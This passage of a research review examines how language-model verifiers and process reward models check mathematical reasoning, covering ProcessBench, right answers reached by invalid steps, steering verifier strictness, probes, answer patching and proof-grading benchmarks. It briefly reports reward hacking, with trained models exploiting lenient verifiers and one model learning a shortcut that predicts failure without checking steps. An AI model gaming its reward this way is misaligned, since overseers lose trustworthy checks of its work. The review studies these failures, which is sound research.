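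Two features of the set-up probably helped. The prompt tells the model to find where the reasoning first becomes invalid and to label every paragraph, so training improved a skill the model was already using. The model also gives its verdict on the final answer separately, so it isn't penalized for rejecting a step in a solution with a right answer.

Writing the check out was essential. When the instruct model had to give its labels without any reasoning, it started at 47.5 and gained only 0.7 points. The researchers explain this with a theorem. Let *R* be the model's internal representation of the problem and solution before it writes anything, *Z* the written check, *D* the final-answer label and *Y* the true step labels. If the model's verdict on the answer is wrong with probability *P*ₑ, then

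$$I(Z;Y\mid R)\ \ge\ H(D\mid R)-H_b(P_e)-H(D\mid Y,R).$$

The left side is the information that the written check adds about the steps. The first term on the right, *H*(*D*|*R*), is the uncertainty about whether the answer is correct before the model starts writing, and *H*_b(*P*ₑ) is the uncertainty that corresponds to the model's error rate. The last term is the uncertainty about the answer's correctness that remains once all the step labels are known. The written check must therefore carry information about the steps if correctness is hard to judge before writing, the model's verdict is usually right, and the step labels largely determine correctness.

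The theorem gives only a weak guarantee. *D* is a yes-or-no label, so the right side can never exceed one bit, whereas identifying one of the eleven possible verdicts on a ten-step solution can take about 3.5 bits. A model could satisfy the theorem just by solving the problem and comparing answers. The theorem can guarantee a check that shows whether something went wrong, but the evidence that the models learned to locate the error comes from the ProcessBench scores.

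During training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct quickly got better at judging final answers, but its score on ProcessBench, which tests step checking, peaked early and then fell. A version that had first learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's output improved at both and then held steady. The researchers think Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct found a shortcut for predicting whether a solution fails without properly checking its steps. Even within a single training run, then, a model that gets better at judging answers may not have gotten better at checking steps.

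### What step labels add

Khalifa and colleagues needed very few step labels because they started from models that could already reason. They had QwQ-32B-Preview write checks of solutions from PRM800K and kept 1,000 in which every verdict matched the human labels, about 8,000 labels in total. A 14-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on these checks beat a scoring PRM built on the same model and trained on all 712,000 labels. On ProcessBench, it beat PRMs trained on this much data by up to 8 points.

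Much of the benefit of fine-tuning came from making the checks more orderly. Without it, changing a few words in the prompt could move a model's score by three or four points. Some models solved the problem from scratch instead of judging the given solution, while others repeated themselves until they reached the length limit. Fine-tuning largely fixed these problems, so the step labels may have done more to make an existing skill usable than to teach a new one.

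*StepWiser* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) rewards the verifier for each step verdict. It uses Monte Carlo step labels, so the information still comes only from final answers. The most successful labelling rule uses both the chance of success after a step and how much the step changed that chance. With these labels, a 7-billion-parameter generative verifier scored 61.9 on ProcessBench, while a scoring verifier trained on the same labels scored 39.7.

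Xiong and colleagues also compare their 61.9 with the 43.9 of *RL Tango* and conclude that verifiers learn much more from step-level signals than from whole-solution verdicts. But the two verifiers differed in their starting models, training data and methods, so the labels may account for only part of the gap. The later results with Qwen3 models also show that training on whole-solution verdicts can produce a much higher score. In Xiong and colleagues' own experiments, some other choices had a large effect. The verifier scored 60.5 with a slightly different labelling rule, but only 47.9 when it had to give verdicts without written reasoning. It also scored 47.9 when 56.5% of the training examples were labelled correct instead of half, because it became too ready to approve.

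An experiment in *ScalePRM* comes closer to isolating the value of step-level information. A model wrote 16 checks of each solution, and the researchers kept one for training. PRMs trained on checks whose overall verdict matched the majority scored 66.6, and those trained on checks that matched the majority on every step scored 67.5. Training on a single unselected check scored 63.9. Agreement on the overall verdict therefore brought most of the gain, and agreement on the steps added less than a point. However, every check already contained step verdicts, so the experiment doesn't show how much a PRM gains from having step labels at all.

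Expert labels help more on harder material. *OPV* trains a verifier for the long chains that reasoning models write. Another model first condenses each chain into the steps that led to the answer, leaving out dead ends and repeated calculations. The verifier then looks for the first error in this summary. To make good use of the experts' time, the researchers ran the current verifier several times on each solution and mostly sent the experts the solutions on which its verdicts disagreed. After several rounds, they had more than 40,000 expert annotations.

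The reward depends on how close the verifier comes to locating the error. If the verifier is wrong about whether the solution contains an error, it gets −1. Otherwise it gets λ to the power of the distance between the step it picks and the correct one, where λ is between 0 and 1, so near misses earn partial credit. The starting model was R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. On the project's own benchmark, without reference answers, the share of exactly correct verdicts rose from 61.7% to 71.9%, and on ProcessBench it rose from 75.8% to 80.9%. Much larger open models did worse on the project's benchmark, including gpt-oss-120b at 57.9%. The researchers suggest that such models may be poor at detecting errors because they trained only on problems with checkable answers.

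Still, the verifier judges only the summary, so it misses errors in any part the summary leaves out and any slip the summarising model corrects without noting the change. This is a bigger problem for monitoring how a model reached its final argument than for judging whether that argument is sound. The method did find faulty reasoning that answer checking had missed, in an estimated 7.0% of the solutions in a public training set filtered only by final answers.

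### How written checks fail

*The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (Zhou, Zhou et al., 2026) distinguishes three ways a generative verifier can fail. It can accept a wrong step, reject a sound one, or detect that a solution is flawed but identify the wrong step as the error. In one example, a solution simplifies (*x* − 16 + 100) − 25 to *x* + 44 when the result should be *x* + 59, and the verifier restates the calculation without redoing it. In another, a solution correctly finds the area of a rectangle that is 4 yards by 5, and the verifier rejects this on the grounds that it isn't clear which side is which.

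Even strong models often identify the wrong step as the error. In the ProcessBench tests in *OPV*, gpt-oss-120b correctly judged whether a solution contained an error 96.2% of the time, but its full verdict, including the location of any error, was correct only 84.7% of the time. In about one solution in nine, it detected an error but placed it at the wrong step. Half of those misplacements were off by only one step.

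A verifier can also name the right step for the wrong reason, which ProcessBench doesn't detect. Two annotators read 60 checks that the instruct model from *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* wrote after its training. The model located the first error in 47 of them but explained the error accurately in only 38.

Models can be much too lenient when judging their own solutions to problems they rarely solve. Feng and colleagues had QwQ-32B judge 64 of its own solutions to each of twelve hard competition problems. Only 18 of the 768 solutions reached the right answer. The model accepted 6 of those 18 (33%) and 168 of the 750 wrong ones (22%), so its approval was weak evidence that a solution was correct.

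#### Adjusting strictness

Zhou and colleagues found that they could make a verifier stricter or more lenient without retraining it. When Qwen3-8B failed, its written check often read like a justification for a verdict it had already reached. The researchers therefore examined the model's hidden state (the numbers the network computes at each token) at the blank line just before it starts discussing a step.

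They took solutions with a known error and had the verifier check each one 16 times, keeping those for which it sometimes found the error and sometimes approved everything. This let them compare both outcomes on the same solutions. Averaging the hidden states before the correct rejections and before the false acceptances, they defined

$$d_{\text{strict}}=\bar h_{\text{true rejection}}-\bar h_{\text{false acceptance}}.$$

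Adding this vector to the hidden state at each blank line made the verifier reject more steps. In the first example, it then redid the calculation and found the mistake. A second vector, built from checks of sound solutions, made the verifier more lenient and corrected its complaint about the rectangle.

Changing the vector changed the verdicts, so the hidden state before a paragraph influences the judgement that follows. The written reasoning can still be useful, because by then the hidden state also reflects everything the model has written about earlier steps. But a fluent explanation is therefore weak evidence that the model reached its verdict by checking.

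Applying either vector to every solution improves one kind of accuracy and harms the other. The group's full method uses the hidden states to estimate whether a solution is free of errors, then makes the verifier more lenient if it probably is and stricter if it probably isn't. It intervenes only at blank lines where the hidden state leans in the opposite direction. On ProcessBench, the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 3.7 points higher with this method than with a vote among several checks, and used a quarter of the computation. The method also worked on Hard2Verify, a set of harder competition solutions.

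Strictness may matter even more when the verifier supplies a training reward. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) tested this in small experiments with formal rules, where a program can check exactly whether each rule was applied correctly. It found that models learned to exploit lenient verifiers, while overly strict ones only weakened the training signal.

### Step labels from a model's own judgement

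If a language model can already recognise many wrong steps, it may be possible to train a PRM without any labels. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* does this with the probabilities that Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct gives to a plus or minus sign after each step. The score for the claim that step *j* is the first error is

$$S(j)=\log p_j^-+\sum_{t<j}\log p_t^+,$$

and the score for "no error" adds up log *p*⁺ over all the steps. Suppose the model gives a plus sign probabilities of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.6 after three steps (invented figures). An error at step 2 then has probability 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, against 0.10 for step 1, 0.108 for step 3 and 0.162 for no error.

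The method improves on this by scoring several solutions together, so that the model reads the proposed verdicts on earlier solutions before it judges the next one. A PRM built on the same model then learns to choose the verdicts with the highest joint score. This PRM located first errors up to 15 percentage points more accurately than the original model when scoring one solution at a time. The training used neither step labels nor final answers, and the researchers state that the original model had not trained on step labels either. Much of the skill must therefore have been present before this training. This may also explain why a few thousand final-answer labels could bring out so much of it in the Qwen3 models.

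The joint score could also become very high when every solution in a batch received the same verdict, regardless of where the errors were, and the researchers had to correct for this. Agreement among a model's judgements doesn't help with an error that the model consistently overlooks, because the PRM would learn to accept it too.

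## Tests with right answers and invalid reasoning

Solutions that reach the right answer by invalid reasoning are the clearest test of whether a verifier can check steps. If the final answer is wrong, some step is almost certainly wrong too, so a verifier can correctly reject the solution by checking only the answer. If the answer and the reasoning are both correct, checking the answer is also enough. A perfect answer checker therefore fails only on solutions with right answers and invalid reasoning, all of which it accepts. A verifier that rejects these solutions while accepting sound ones must be using the reasoning.

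### Hidden errors in ProcessBench

Trace errors are common on hard problems. The table gives the counts Zheng and colleagues report for the half of ProcessBench solutions that have right answers.

| Problems | Right answers | With a wrong step | Share with a wrong step (%) | Share sound (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 200 | 7 | 3.5 | 96.5 |
| MATH | 500 | 94 | 18.8 | 81.2 |
| OlympiadBench | 500 | 161 | 32.2 | 67.8 |
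| Omni-MATH | 500 | 259 | 51.8 | 48.2 |

A perfect answer checker would accept exactly these 1,700 solutions, so the last column gives the share of accepted solutions whose reasoning is valid. That share is 96.5% on GSM8K and 48.2% on Omni-MATH. More than half of the Omni-MATH solutions it accepts would therefore contain invalid reasoning, even though it judges every final answer correctly.

A verifier's overall score on ProcessBench can hide a failure to catch invalid reasoning that leads to a right answer. Of the benchmark's 2,221 flawed solutions, 1,700 (77%) have wrong answers, so checking the answer is enough to show that they contain an error. ProcessBench also requires the verifier to locate the error, which can't be done by checking the answer alone, but a verifier could still earn most of its score on those 1,700 solutions.

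The rates come from open models released by 2024, and newer models may make fewer such errors on the same problems. But the rates rose with difficulty for every model that wrote solutions, and no model stood out as especially prone to trace errors.

Zhang and colleagues measured how often PRMs located the error in the 521 solutions with reasoning errors. Their averages give each problem set equal weight, so the seven GSM8K solutions count as much as the 259 from Omni-MATH. If we weight every solution equally instead, their 72-billion-parameter PRM located 66% of the errors and their 7-billion-parameter PRM located 56%. A PRM trained on the human labels of PRM800K located 33%, and one trained on the Monte Carlo labels of Math-Shepherd located 4%.

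Some errors are hard to find whether or not the final answer is right, so it helps to compare these rates with those for solutions with wrong answers. Zhang and colleagues don't report the wrong-answer rates separately, but subtracting the trace errors from their results for all flawed solutions gives the following approximate rates.

| PRM | Source of labels | MATH, wrong answer (%) | MATH, right answer (%) | Omni-MATH, wrong answer (%) | Omni-MATH, right answer (%) |
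|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on Math-Shepherd | Monte Carlo | 21 | 10 | 5 | 1 |
| EurusPRM, second version | Final answers | 38 | 28 | 24 | 21 |
| Trained on PRM800K | Human readers | 48 | 50 | 31 | 28 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Monte Carlo, filtered by a judge | 68 | 68 | 55 | 56 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Monte Carlo, filtered by a judge | 74 | 77 | 65 | 64 |

The three PRMs whose labels depended on a person or a model reading the steps found errors almost equally well whether or not the final answer was right. The two that learned only from final answers found fewer errors when the answer was right, most clearly on MATH. Monte Carlo labeling can explain this result for the Math-Shepherd PRM. It tends to label a wrong step as correct if the model can still reach the right answer from it, and in a solution with a trace error the model has already done so. The PRM is therefore trained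 to accept the kind of error that this test contains.

### Trace errors from newer models

Reasoning models also reach right answers by unsound routes. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Right Is Not Enough*, had DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B solve 146 competition problems that have a definite answer. The models got 117 right, but mathematics graduate students judged the reasoning sound in only 58 of those, or 49.6%. On problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, 13 answers were right and none had sound reasoning. (The paper also claims that 57.7% of a sample from a public training set, OpenMathReasoning, is flawed. Its own counts show that 57.7% is the share of right answers in that sample with *sound* reasoning.)

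In one of the flawed solutions, the unknown *x* is the length of a side of a triangle. The solution arrives at

$$\frac{5(x-3)}{x-5}$$

and declares that this equals 3, which is the correct answer to the problem. But the expression isn't constant: at *x* = 10 it is 7. The paper's explanation names only this last step, yet the solution had already gone wrong in its third step, where it uses 0 instead of 4 for the height of one corner. A verifier that reported the third step would be right about the first error.

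It is unclear where the correct 3 came from. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) links sudden jumps in reasoning that land on the right answer with models recalling the answer instead of deriving it. But the evidence is correlational, and a model could make the same jump if the answer were easy to guess.

The OpenMathReasoning problems also provide a small test of language models as judges. The graduate students found 26 of the 56 solutions flawed, and 22 of those 26 have right answers. Guo and colleagues report F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, for detecting flawed solutions. A rule that flagged only the four wrong answers would score 26.7. OpenAI's o1 scored 20.0, QwQ-32B 37.8 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 70.4. Qwen3-32B's score rose from 40.0 with a general request to check the solution to 65.3 when the prompt also listed kinds of error such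 as guessing and circular argument, and to 72.7 when the model judged each step separately with the same list. With only 26 flawed solutions these scores are imprecise, but they suggest that the model missed some errors because of how it checked the solutions rather than because it couldn't recognise the errors.

Choosing among more solutions doesn't remove trace errors either. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B, the ORM that scored 38.9 on ProcessBench, to select solutions to problems from the AIME, an American competition. As the number of candidates grew, more of the selected solutions had right answers, but human readers still found unsound reasoning in some of those. In the earlier study by Uesato and colleagues, reranking with an ORM greatly reduced trace error on grade-school problems.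 The results may differ because AIME problems are harder, so the model less often writes a sound solution for the ORM to select.

#### Shortcuts without a false step

A right answer can also come from a solution that contains no false statement but avoids the reasoning the problem was meant to test. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) call this solution hacking and look for it in eleven models' answers to hard science and mathematics questions. Their detector uses a vote among two or three language models. The share of right answers it classified as shortcuts ranged from 8.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 44.1% for GPT-4.1, and was 21.0% for GPT-5.5. The share of all solutions classified as shortcuts rose from 2.2% on easy problems to 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions.

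These rates don't measure wrong steps, because a solution can count as a hack even if every step is valid. In one case, a model is given the 32-digit product of six consecutive primes and has to find them. It estimates their size from the sixth root, tests nearby numbers, and multiplies candidates until the product matches. Ren and colleagues count this as a hack because it replaces the intended number theory with a search. But a whole number has only one prime factorisation, so the matching product proves the answer, and a step checker would be right to accept the solution.

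The paper describes its rates as lower bounds because the detector missed 39% of the hacks that experts identified. But the detector also flagged 17% of the clean solutions. If both error rates held everywhere, it would overcount hacks whenever fewer than about 30% of solutions were hacks, so the lower reported rates in particular may be too high.

### Keeping the answer and spoiling the reasoning

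Natural errors differ in many ways, which makes it hard to tell why a verifier misses them. Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, created errors by adding flaws to the reasoning in sound solutions while keeping the final answers unchanged. Their 1,001 flawed solutions to GSM8K and MATH problems contain four kinds of flaw.

- **Missing premises (258 solutions).** The problem loses a fact that the solution still uses, so nobody could solve it as stated.
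- **Shuffled reasoning (259).** The steps appear in random order, and some use results that come later.
- **Missing reasoning (228).** An essential step is gone.
- **Circular reasoning (256).** A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, has rewritten the solution so that it asserts the answer in impressive language without deriving it.

Two control sets of 861 solutions each cover the cases in which the answer and reasoning are both right or both wrong. One contains the original sound solutions. The other contains solutions that Gemini 3 Flash wrote with faulty reasoning and a wrong answer. The models graded every solution from 0 to 3, using a rubric and six graded examples. A verdict counted as correct if a sound solution got 3 or a flawed one got less than 3.

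Sun and colleagues tested nine reasoning models, including o1, DeepSeek-R1, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5. They also had 195 adults in the United States each solve three problems and grade nine solutions under the same rubric. They tested three PRMs as well, along with a model called Jev, which grades a whole solution at once.

| Who or what judged | Problems solved (%) | Sound solutions passed (%) | Flaws detected, wrong answer (%) | Flaws detected, right answer (%) |
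|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine reasoning models | 94.7 or more | 90.5–96.6 | 97.4–99.9 | 25.2–83.4 |
| 195 people | 80.8 | 83.1 | 80.3 | 74.5 |
| Three PRMs and Jev | – | 79.3–89.8 | 69.5–93.8 | 41.6–67.8 |
| A rule that checks only the answer | – | 100 | 100 | 0 |

The reasoning models did very well when checking the answer would have been enough, but much worse when it wasn't. Detection rates in the last column ranged from 25.2% for o1 to 83.4% for Claude Fable 5, with GPT-5 at 51.6% and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 78.9%. All nine models rejected flawed solutions more often than sound ones, so none behaved exactly like the answer-only rule, though o1 came fairly close.

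People's rate of detecting the flawed solutions was only 6.3 percentage points below their success rate at solving the problems. They also spent less time grading than solving, while the models wrote more when grading these solutions than when solving the problems.

These results don't establish that people check reasoning better than the models do. The participants saw only problems based on GSM8K, while the models also graded solutions to harder MATH problems, where they did worse. People also rejected 17% of the sound solutions, while no model rejected more than 9.5%. The participants' success in the last column may therefore partly reflect what Zhou and colleagues call strictness, a general readiness to reject. When we average the rates of correct judgments on sound solutions and on flawed ones with right answers, people score 79%, GPT-5 at most 74%, and Claude Fable 5 at least 87%.

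#### Different flaws in the two flawed sets

The solutions with wrong answers contain different mistakes from those with right answers. Gemini 3 Flash wrote the wrong-answer solutions with any kind of plausible mistake, such as a wrong formula or a misread problem, but never simply deleted or reordered steps. The gap between the last two columns could therefore come from the kind of flaw as well as from the answer. Sun and colleagues ruled out writing style as an explanation. They generated 240 more wrong solutions that imitated the style of the originals, and the five models they retested still caught 89% to nearly 100% of them.

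The kind of flaw probably explains much of the PRMs' drop in detection on flawed solutions with right answers. In this test, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B flagged 93.8% of the wrong-answer solutions but only 67.8% of the flawed ones with right answers, whereas on the natural errors in ProcessBench it did equally well with either kind of answer. Among the flawed solutions with right answers, it caught 91% of the circular ones but only 49% of those with a missing step. When it missed one of these flaws, its scores stayed above 0.8 to the end, as they did on sound solutions.

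Sun and colleagues suggest that a PRM may give too little weight to earlier steps. When a step is missing, the next line can be true and well formed even though the written steps don't support it. They also suggest that Monte Carlo labels cause the problem, since a strong model will often fill in the missing step and reach the right answer. That explanation fits this PRM less well because its training data went through consensus filtering.

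### How the answer affects the verdict

Sun and colleagues tested whether the right answer itself misleads the models by examining the text the models generate while grading, their hidden states, and what happens when the answer changes.

#### The written checks

Another language model, Claude Haiku 5.5, sorted the written checks by method and by how they treated the flaw. In many checks, the model solved the problem itself and compared answers. On flawed solutions with right answers, the models often overlooked the flaw or noticed something odd and explained it away. They rarely explained away what they noticed when the answer was wrong.

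In one case, a cyclist makes two stops on a 60-mile trip, one after 20 miles and the other 15 miles before the end. The solution works out that 40 miles remain after the first stop and then states that the stops are 25 miles apart, without subtracting the 15. DeepSeek-R1 noticed the missing subtraction, assumed the student had done it "internally", and gave full marks.

In a more debatable example, Jeff has 60 vehicles and twice as many cars as trucks. The circular solution appeals to an invented "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium" and asserts that he has 20 trucks. GPT-6 Astra gave it full marks, crediting the student with an equation that, as Sun and colleagues point out, the student never wrote. However, the student did write that 20 and its double add up to 60. This confirms the answer without deriving it, and some human markers would accept it.

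The classification is only moderately reliable. On 100 checks that the researchers also sorted by hand, Claude Haiku 5.5 agreed with them on the method in 73 and on the treatment of the flaw in 75. For models whose full reasoning isn't public, Haiku had only a summary to work from. *C2-Faith* (2026) reports a similar change of language in another judge, o4-mini, which tended to write that a step "directly follows" when it wrongly accepted an altered one. It made this mistake more often with steps made of procedural phrases than with steps that had concrete mathematics to recompute.

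#### Probes of the hidden states

A probe is a simple classifier used to predict a property from a model's hidden states, in this case whether the reasoning is valid. Probing requires access to a model's internals, so Sun and colleagues used four open models: GPT-oss-20B and three Qwen3 models with 0.6, 4 and 235 billion parameters. They prompted the models to reject any solution with a logical gap, even if its answer was right, but all four still accepted many flawed solutions.

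Sun and colleagues trained a probe on sound and flawed solutions that the model had classified correctly. For GPT-oss-20B, the probe was right about 89% of the time on new solutions that the model had also classified correctly. Its accuracy fell below 50% on flawed solutions that the model had accepted. As the model wrote its check of such a solution, the probe's estimated probability that the solution was valid rose from about 0.5 to above 0.8 just before the verdict. They conclude that a right answer corrupts the model's internal representation of the reasoning.

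A simpler explanation is that the probe learned to predict the model's verdict, and its rising estimate may just reflect the model reaching that verdict. In the probe's training data, the model went on to accept every sound solution and reject every flawed one, so predicting the verdict would work as well on those data as detecting flaws. A probe that predicted the verdict would necessarily fail on flawed solutions that the model accepts.

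A probe trained on all three groups should avoid this problem. In the main analysis for GPT-oss-20B, even this probe does little better than chance on the solutions that fooled the model. But in an appendix that breaks down results by kind of flaw, a probe trained on the same three groups does much better.

| Flaw | GPT-oss-20B: model (%) | GPT-oss-20B: probe (%) | Qwen3-4B: model (%) | Qwen3-4B: probe (%) | Qwen3-235B: model (%) | Qwen3-235B: probe (%) |
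|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circular reasoning | 93.7 | 97.3 | 88.3 | 95.8 | 100.0 | 98.1 |
| Missing premises | 68.2 | 66.4 | 63.0 | 68.0 | 73.2 | 78.0 |
| Shuffled reasoning | 22.8 | 84.0 | 17.2 | 84.1 | 50.0 | 92.5 |
| Missing reasoning | 41.1 | 56.9 | 13.7 | 65.5 | 37.5 | 70.0 |

GPT-oss-20B rejected 22.8% of the shuffled solutions, while the probe recognised 84.0%. If both figures describe the same solutions, the probe must have recognised at least 79% of the ones the model accepted, which is hard to reconcile with a result near chance. According to the appendix, the gap suggests that the models detect disorder internally but accept the solutions anyway, whereas according to the main text, the information is lost. The probe may also have learned superficial signs of shuffling that the model never uses to judge validity, such as a solution that opens with "Then". The probe results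 therefore don't show whether the models fail to detect these flaws or detect but ignore them.

#### Patching the answer

Patching provides stronger evidence because it tests the effect of changing something inside the model. Sun and colleagues copied flawed solutions that a model had accepted and changed the answer in each copy, usually to the right number plus one. They ran the model on the copy and saved its hidden states at the tokens of the wrong answer. Then they ran it on the original solution, replaced the hidden states at the right answer with the saved ones, and let the model write its check as usual. The rest of the input was identical, so any change in the verdict must come from the answer.

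| Model | Verdicts changed by editing the text of the answer (%) | By patching all layers (%) | By patching one layer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-20B | 69.8 | 55.6 | 14.2 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 80.5 | 80.5 | 47.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 50.5 | 52.2 | 27.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 87.3 | 85.6 | 44.1 |

Patching every layer turned between 52% and 86% of the mistaken acceptances into rejections. The right answer was a cause of those acceptances, since the model would have rejected the same steps with a different answer. A verifier that judged only the reasoning wouldn't change its verdict when the answer changed. The effect appeared for every kind of flaw that had fooled a model often enough to test.

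But when a model rejects a solution whose right answer has been patched to a wrong one, that doesn't show it checked the steps, because a model that checked only answers would reject it too. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-oss-20B accepted a circular solution to an algebra problem before patching. Afterwards it multiplied out the expression, got 21*a*⁵ where the patched answer had 22*a*⁵, and rejected the solution for that mismatch rather than for the circular argument. The paper still classes this as "strict rejection", a category meant for checks that identify the flaw, so the increase in strict rejections after patching doesn't prove that the models found more flaws.

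The experiment therefore shows that the models rely on the answer, but not how well they would check the reasoning without it. Deleting the answer would test that more directly than replacing it with a wrong one.

### Fair omissions and artificial flaws

A solution with a missing step isn't always invalid. Every written argument leaves something out, and how much it can fairly omit depends on the reader. Many teachers would forgive the missing subtraction in the cyclist example. People in the study by Sun and colleagues were close to chance at detecting missing steps. None of the six graded examples showed a missing step, although the rubric listed "logical leaps" as a fault.

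Other studies have also found omissions difficult to detect. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), they were the hardest type of flaw for both people and models to detect. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) found ten cases in which a verifier accepted a solution that lacked an important step, but in most of them the approach could plausibly have led to a correct proof. Poor results on omissions can therefore reflect a real weakness, disagreement about how much a solution has to spell out, or both.

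This objection can't explain all the flaws that GPT-5 and o1 missed. GPT-5 missed about 484 of the 1,001 flaws. Even if those included all 228 missing steps and we excluded them, it would still have missed about a third or more of the remaining flaws, and o1 would have missed at least two thirds. Claude Fable 5 missed only about 166 flaws, so all of its misses could be missing steps. Failing to flag shuffled steps is harder to excuse, because the graded examples included a shuffled solution with a score of 1.

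The flaws are also artificial. Models rarely write their steps in random order or justify a sum with invented principles, so the detection rates don't predict how many errors a verifier would miss in ordinary use. The trace errors in ProcessBench and the solutions collected by Guo and colleagues are more informative about that, and they also show large differences between verifiers. The artificial flaws are more useful for studying causes, because the researchers knew exactly what they had changed.

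Sun and colleagues suspect that the weakness comes from training that rewards right answers, but they acknowledge that they didn't test this. They compared nine finished models, and the training details for most of them aren't public. The Qwen3 experiments in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* count against a simple version of the idea, because rewarding those models for correct verdicts on final answers made them much better at finding errors. Sun and colleagues note that Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5 did better than the other models on missing premises and shuffled steps, and think the developers of these two models may already have found ways to improve how models check reasoning. To test whether the rewards cause the weakness, researchers would have to train copies of one model with different rewards and have them grade the same flawed solutions.

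## Grading proofs, where there is no answer to match

A verifier can often judge a numerical solution by solving the problem itself and comparing answers. This doesn't work for a proof, because the problem already states the conclusion. Sound and flawed proofs both end with that conclusion, so a flawed proof is like a numerical solution that reaches the right answer through invalid reasoning.

A verifier can reject a flawed proof for the wrong reason, so skill at judging whole proofs isn't the same as skill at checking their steps, even though the verdict depends on every step. A test therefore has to score the verdict and the objection separately.

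Even grading a proof as a whole is difficult. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, inserted errors into correct proofs of six American olympiad problems to produce 48 solutions, which two experts graded from 0 to 7. On a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements most, the experts' agreement with each other was 0.76, while no model's agreement with them exceeded 0.53 when it saw only the problem and the proof. Adding a reference solution and marking scheme raised the models' agreement with the experts by 0.06 on average. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* avoided some of this difficulty by studying written proofs for problems with final answers, since a known answer makes a proof easier to judge.

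### Verdicts and locations in Hard2Verify

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) contains 200 solutions that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote to 80 recent competition problems. For 78.5% of the solutions, the problem calls for a proof or another open-ended response. Human experts spent more than 500 hours labelling all 1,860 steps. A step failed if it contained an error, lacked a necessary justification or built on an earlier error, and one failed step made the whole solution incorrect. By this standard, 42 of the 200 solutions were correct.

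The group tested 29 verifiers. The table converts the published percentages for eight of them into counts. Each model labelled every step, and those labels determine both its verdict and the first error it marked.

| Model | Sound solutions passed (of 42) | Flawed solutions rejected (of 158) | First error located (of 158) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 36 | 148 | 107 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34 | 143 | 81 |
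| GPT-5-mini | 34 | 131 | 82 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 37 | 126 | 81 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 38 | 122 | 67 |
| o3 | 38 | 120 | 72 |
| o4-mini | 41 | 111 | 58 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 41 | 93 | 38 |

GPT-5 rejected 148 flawed solutions but located the first error in only 107. In the other 41, it either objected to a sound step or missed the first error and flagged a later step. Claude Sonnet 4 located the first error in fewer than half of the flawed solutions it rejected. On ProcessBench's F1 metric, GPT-5 scored 89.5 for verdicts and 75.7 for locations. Its location score was 69.7 when the prompt asked only for the first wrong step.

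Across all 29 verifiers, models that rank high on verdicts generally rank high on location too, with a rank correlation of about 0.94 between the two published F1 scores. Much of this correlation comes from weak models that accept nearly everything and so do badly on both. Llama-3.3-70B, for example, located 2 of the 158 errors. Among the seven verifiers with the best verdicts, the correlation is only 0.21, though it rises to 0.68 if we take the locations from the same step labels as the verdicts. Seven models are too few for a precise estimate, but verdict scores are a poor way to choose among strong verifiers when location matters.

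The test is also much harder than ProcessBench for PRMs. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B fell from 78.3 there to 37.3 here.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

These scores date from October 2025. *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 888 model-written proofs at undergraduate and doctoral level. Experts read each proof to the end instead of stopping at the first error, because an early slip in notation may be harmless while a later mistake ruins the argument. They marked the first fatal error separately from errors that a small correction would fix. Another model then compared the errors each verifier reported with the experts' analysis, and its scores agreed with human assessments 96.7% of the time.

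| Model | Valid proofs accepted (%) | Invalid proofs rejected (%) | Invalid proofs rejected for the right reason (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5-xhigh | 78.9 | 73.3 | 55.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1 | 70.6 | 55.8 |
| GLM-5.2 | 82.5 | 66.9 | 51.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0 | 49.0 | 39.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4 | 37.9 | 35.0 |

When GPT-5.5 correctly rejected a proof, its objection was wrong or incomplete about a quarter of the time. For Claude Opus 4.8 the rate was about one in thirteen, but that model accepted most invalid proofs. These rates probably overstate how often verifiers fail on ordinary proofs, because Kong and colleagues selected proofs on which a smaller verifier gave inconsistent verdicts.

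The study also classified the mistakes of two verifiers. GPT-5.5 wrongly rejected 95 valid proofs, 94 of them because it was too strict and treated conventional omissions, equivalent formulations or unimportant notation as serious errors. Intern-S2-Preview-35B rejected only 17 valid proofs but accepted 251 invalid ones, compared with 112 for GPT-5.5. Most of the errors that either model missed were false claims, unjustified leaps, circular arguments or miscalculations, and most of the rest were incomplete arguments or wrong references to earlier steps.

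A verifier may miss a gap in a proof because it fills the gap itself. Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, describe a case in which gpt-oss-120B invented a missing justification and then accepted the proof. They found a prompt that uses this tendency by telling the model to repair the proof and to reject it if the repair was more than trivial. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) reports a related fault in its own grader, which sometimes gave partial credit to a proof built on a false claim because it treated the error as a missing explanation.

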